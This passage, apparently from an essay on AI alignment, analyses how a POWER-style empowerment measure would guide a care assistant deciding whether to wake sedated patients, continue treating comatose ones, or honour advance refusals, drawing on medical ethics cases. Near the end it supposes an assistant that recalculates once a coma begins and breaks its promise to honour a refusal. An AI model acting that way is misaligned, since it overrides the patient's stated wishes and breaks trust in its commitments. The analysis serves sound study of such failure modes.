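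Two separate systems could easily end up in this position. Suppose one controls the window and the other controls the drug, and each loses a little by acting, say 0.01 on the POWER scale. If each expects the other to act, both act, so their expectations are correct and the patient's score is 0.777. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither acts, because acting alone would lose 0.01 and achieve nothing. Their expectations are again correct, and the patient dies.

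Forecasts can also be circular within one system, because the scores and the assistant's behaviour depend on each other. Heitzig and Potham (2025) show that there is a single solution when the world never returns to an earlier state, since the calculation can work backwards from the end. They only conjecture that a suitable method could single out one solution when states repeat. A patient whose condition stays the same hour after hour is in a repeated state unless the model includes the time.

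Their robot also chooses its actions probabilistically, favouring those it rates higher, so even its own next decision is uncertain. Suppose it has only one chance to give the drug. With the earlier figures for waking and unconscious hours, and the degree of maximisation from the 2025 experiment, it wakes the patient 99.9 per cent of the time. If ten people who died earlier stay in the count, that falls to 59 per cent.

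The robot might also break down before the eight hours end. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a small chance at each step that the robot stops working, to discourage plans that leave people dependent on it. With a 2 per cent chance of permanent failure each hour, the patient's chance of waking is 0.98⁸, or 85 per cent, and their score on final outcomes drops from 1.74 bits to 1.28. Showing a nurse how to give the drug would bring the score back to 1.74 bits, which gives the robot a reason to do it.

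### Scoring the best the assistant could do

A designer can keep the assistant's plan out of the patient's score by assuming that the assistant will do the best it can, which sets a to 1. The sedated patient then has a POWER of 0.777 whatever the assistant plans, and the assistant will open the window. But the score doesn't rise when the assistant gives the drug, so this version, like the measure based on permitted interventions, gives it no reason to wake anyone.

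Like that measure, it depends on which rescues count as available. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* explains that Bernat's definition of irreversible loss refers to any known technology. A machine that circulates and oxygenates blood outside the body is a known technology, but many hospitals don't have one. If the list of rescues includes the machine, the score of a patient in a village clinic counts a rescue that nobody there can perform. If the list includes only what is in the building, moving the machine to another town lowers the score of everyone who might have needed it. The second list is more useful to an assistant that can send for equipment, because the score then reflects the benefit of having the machine nearby.

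The opposite assumption is that the assistant will do the worst it can. The 2025 paper models people as expecting the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment, but it still scores their power on what the robot will actually do. If a designer also used the worst case for scoring, a sedated patient would score the same as a dead one until the assistant had bound itself to give the drug. The assistant would then have a strong reason to make that commitment before anyone was sedated.

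Two scores, one for the forecast and one for the best available behaviour, would distinguish incapacity the assistant cannot end from incapacity it will not end. The difference in POWER is 0.277 × (1 − q) for the sedated patient, which is how much the assistant is withholding, and zero for someone with an irreversible loss. A doctor checking on the assistant would learn little from a forecast score of 0.5 alone, but could see from a best-case score of 0.777 beside it that the patient needs only the drug.

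### When nobody knows who will recover

Some people with severe brain injuries remain unconscious, or only minimally conscious, for weeks or much longer, which doctors call a prolonged disorder of consciousness. For these patients, r is between 0 and 1, and doctors have to estimate it.

POWER gives an assistant a reason to continue treatment at any chance above zero, provided the treatment costs nothing. In practice this is close to a view that the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues defended in 1979. Clinton explains that they thought nobody could prove that a loss of brain function was permanent unless the brain was destroyed, so they wanted to treat every comatose patient as living. An assistant that never estimates a chance at exactly zero will likewise never have a reason to stop. Goal-attainment power based on final outcomes errs in the other direction and ranks death above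 a 40 per cent chance of full recovery.

Estimates of the chance of recovery can be too low if they count patients who died because treatment stopped as patients who could not have recovered. Suppose 100 patients have the same injury and 30 of them would wake after a year of treatment. If doctors stop treating 60 of the patients, chosen at random, and those 60 die, only about 12 of the 100 will wake. An assistant that learned from these records without accounting for who was treated would put the chance of recovery at 12 per cent instead of 30. If it used that figure to decide whom to treat, later records would show even fewer recoveries. It should estimate r from the patients whose treatment continued, although doctors in a real hospital don't choose those patients at random, so this estimate could also be biased.

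Squaring the chance of recovery creates another distortion. Suppose a patient's chance is 20 per cent, and a brain scan would show whether it is 40 per cent or zero, with the two results equally likely. If the goals cover every state, the patient scores 0.22 bits before the scan and an average of 0.37 bits after it. The assistant would therefore order the scan even if the result could not change the treatment. Average POWER stays at 0.555, so by that measure the scan is worth ordering only if someone will act on the result.

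In a reply to Veatch, the philosopher Elizabeth Linehan argued that treating a living human as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living human. This gives an assistant reason to require strong evidence before giving up on anyone, and to prefer waiting when that preserves the chance of recovery. It can do both without knowing what the patient wants.

### What a forecast leaves out

For the healthy sedated patient, a forecast can largely replace explicit preferences, because waking them opens every choice they would otherwise have had, and they can still reject any of those choices. With a severe injury, the forecast may include outcomes that the patient can't reject later. Suppose that with treatment there is a 30 per cent chance of full recovery, a 30 per cent chance of waking with no ability to affect anything, and a 40 per cent chance of never waking. Ignoring delay, POWER is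 0.59 with treatment and 0.5 without it. One person might happily take that chance, while another might think that waking with no ability to affect anything would be far worse than death. The right decision is different for each of them, even though they have the same forecast and the same score.

Medicine deals with this by asking people in advance. In an advance refusal, a person who is able to decide states which treatments they don't want if they later become unable to speak for themselves. In the article on extracorporeal resuscitation, the reason for not restarting a patient's circulation is either futility or conflict with the patient's goals of care. A futile treatment has an r close to zero. The second reason depends on what the patient wants, so a designer who adopts the medical standard of permanence also makes the measure depend on the patient's preferences. Neither reason applies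 when the assistant leaves a healthy patient sedated.

A Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. According to Clinton, there was then no consistently accepted way to take a living comatose patient off life support, and calling the patient dead removed the duty to continue. In 1976, the *Quinlan* case established that a surrogate could end life-sustaining treatment for a patient who couldn't decide, so no one had to claim that the patient was already dead in order to stop. An assistant using a measure without preferences is in the same position as doctors before *Quinlan*, because its only ground for stopping is that the patient scores no better than a corpse.

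No choice of horizon, discount factor or goal prior can fix this. Two patients may have identical injuries and prospects, but one has signed a document refusing life support and the other has signed one asking for every possible treatment. A calculation that uses only the possible states and their probabilities, with a fixed goal prior, must give both patients the same score.

Such a measure most strongly supports respecting a refusal when it is applied at the time of signing, while the person is still awake, because being able to decide what will happen during a coma is a form of power. Suppose someone is about to enter a coma and would have a 20 per cent chance of waking to the four towns if treated. Ignoring delay, and counting a coma that never ends as death, their POWER at the time of signing is 0.56 if the assistant will treat them even if they refuse, and 0.567 if it will honour a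 refusal. The assistant therefore has a small reason to promise to honour a refusal, even without knowing what the person will decide.

But once the coma begins, treatment still scores 0.56 and death 0.5, so an assistant that recalculated would treat the patient and break its promise. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make binding commitments where it can, because people plan better when they know how it will react. An assistant bound to honour refusals would have to let this patient die. Without that commitment, it could let the patient die only by treating the signed document as evidence of what this particular person wants, which is an explicit preference.
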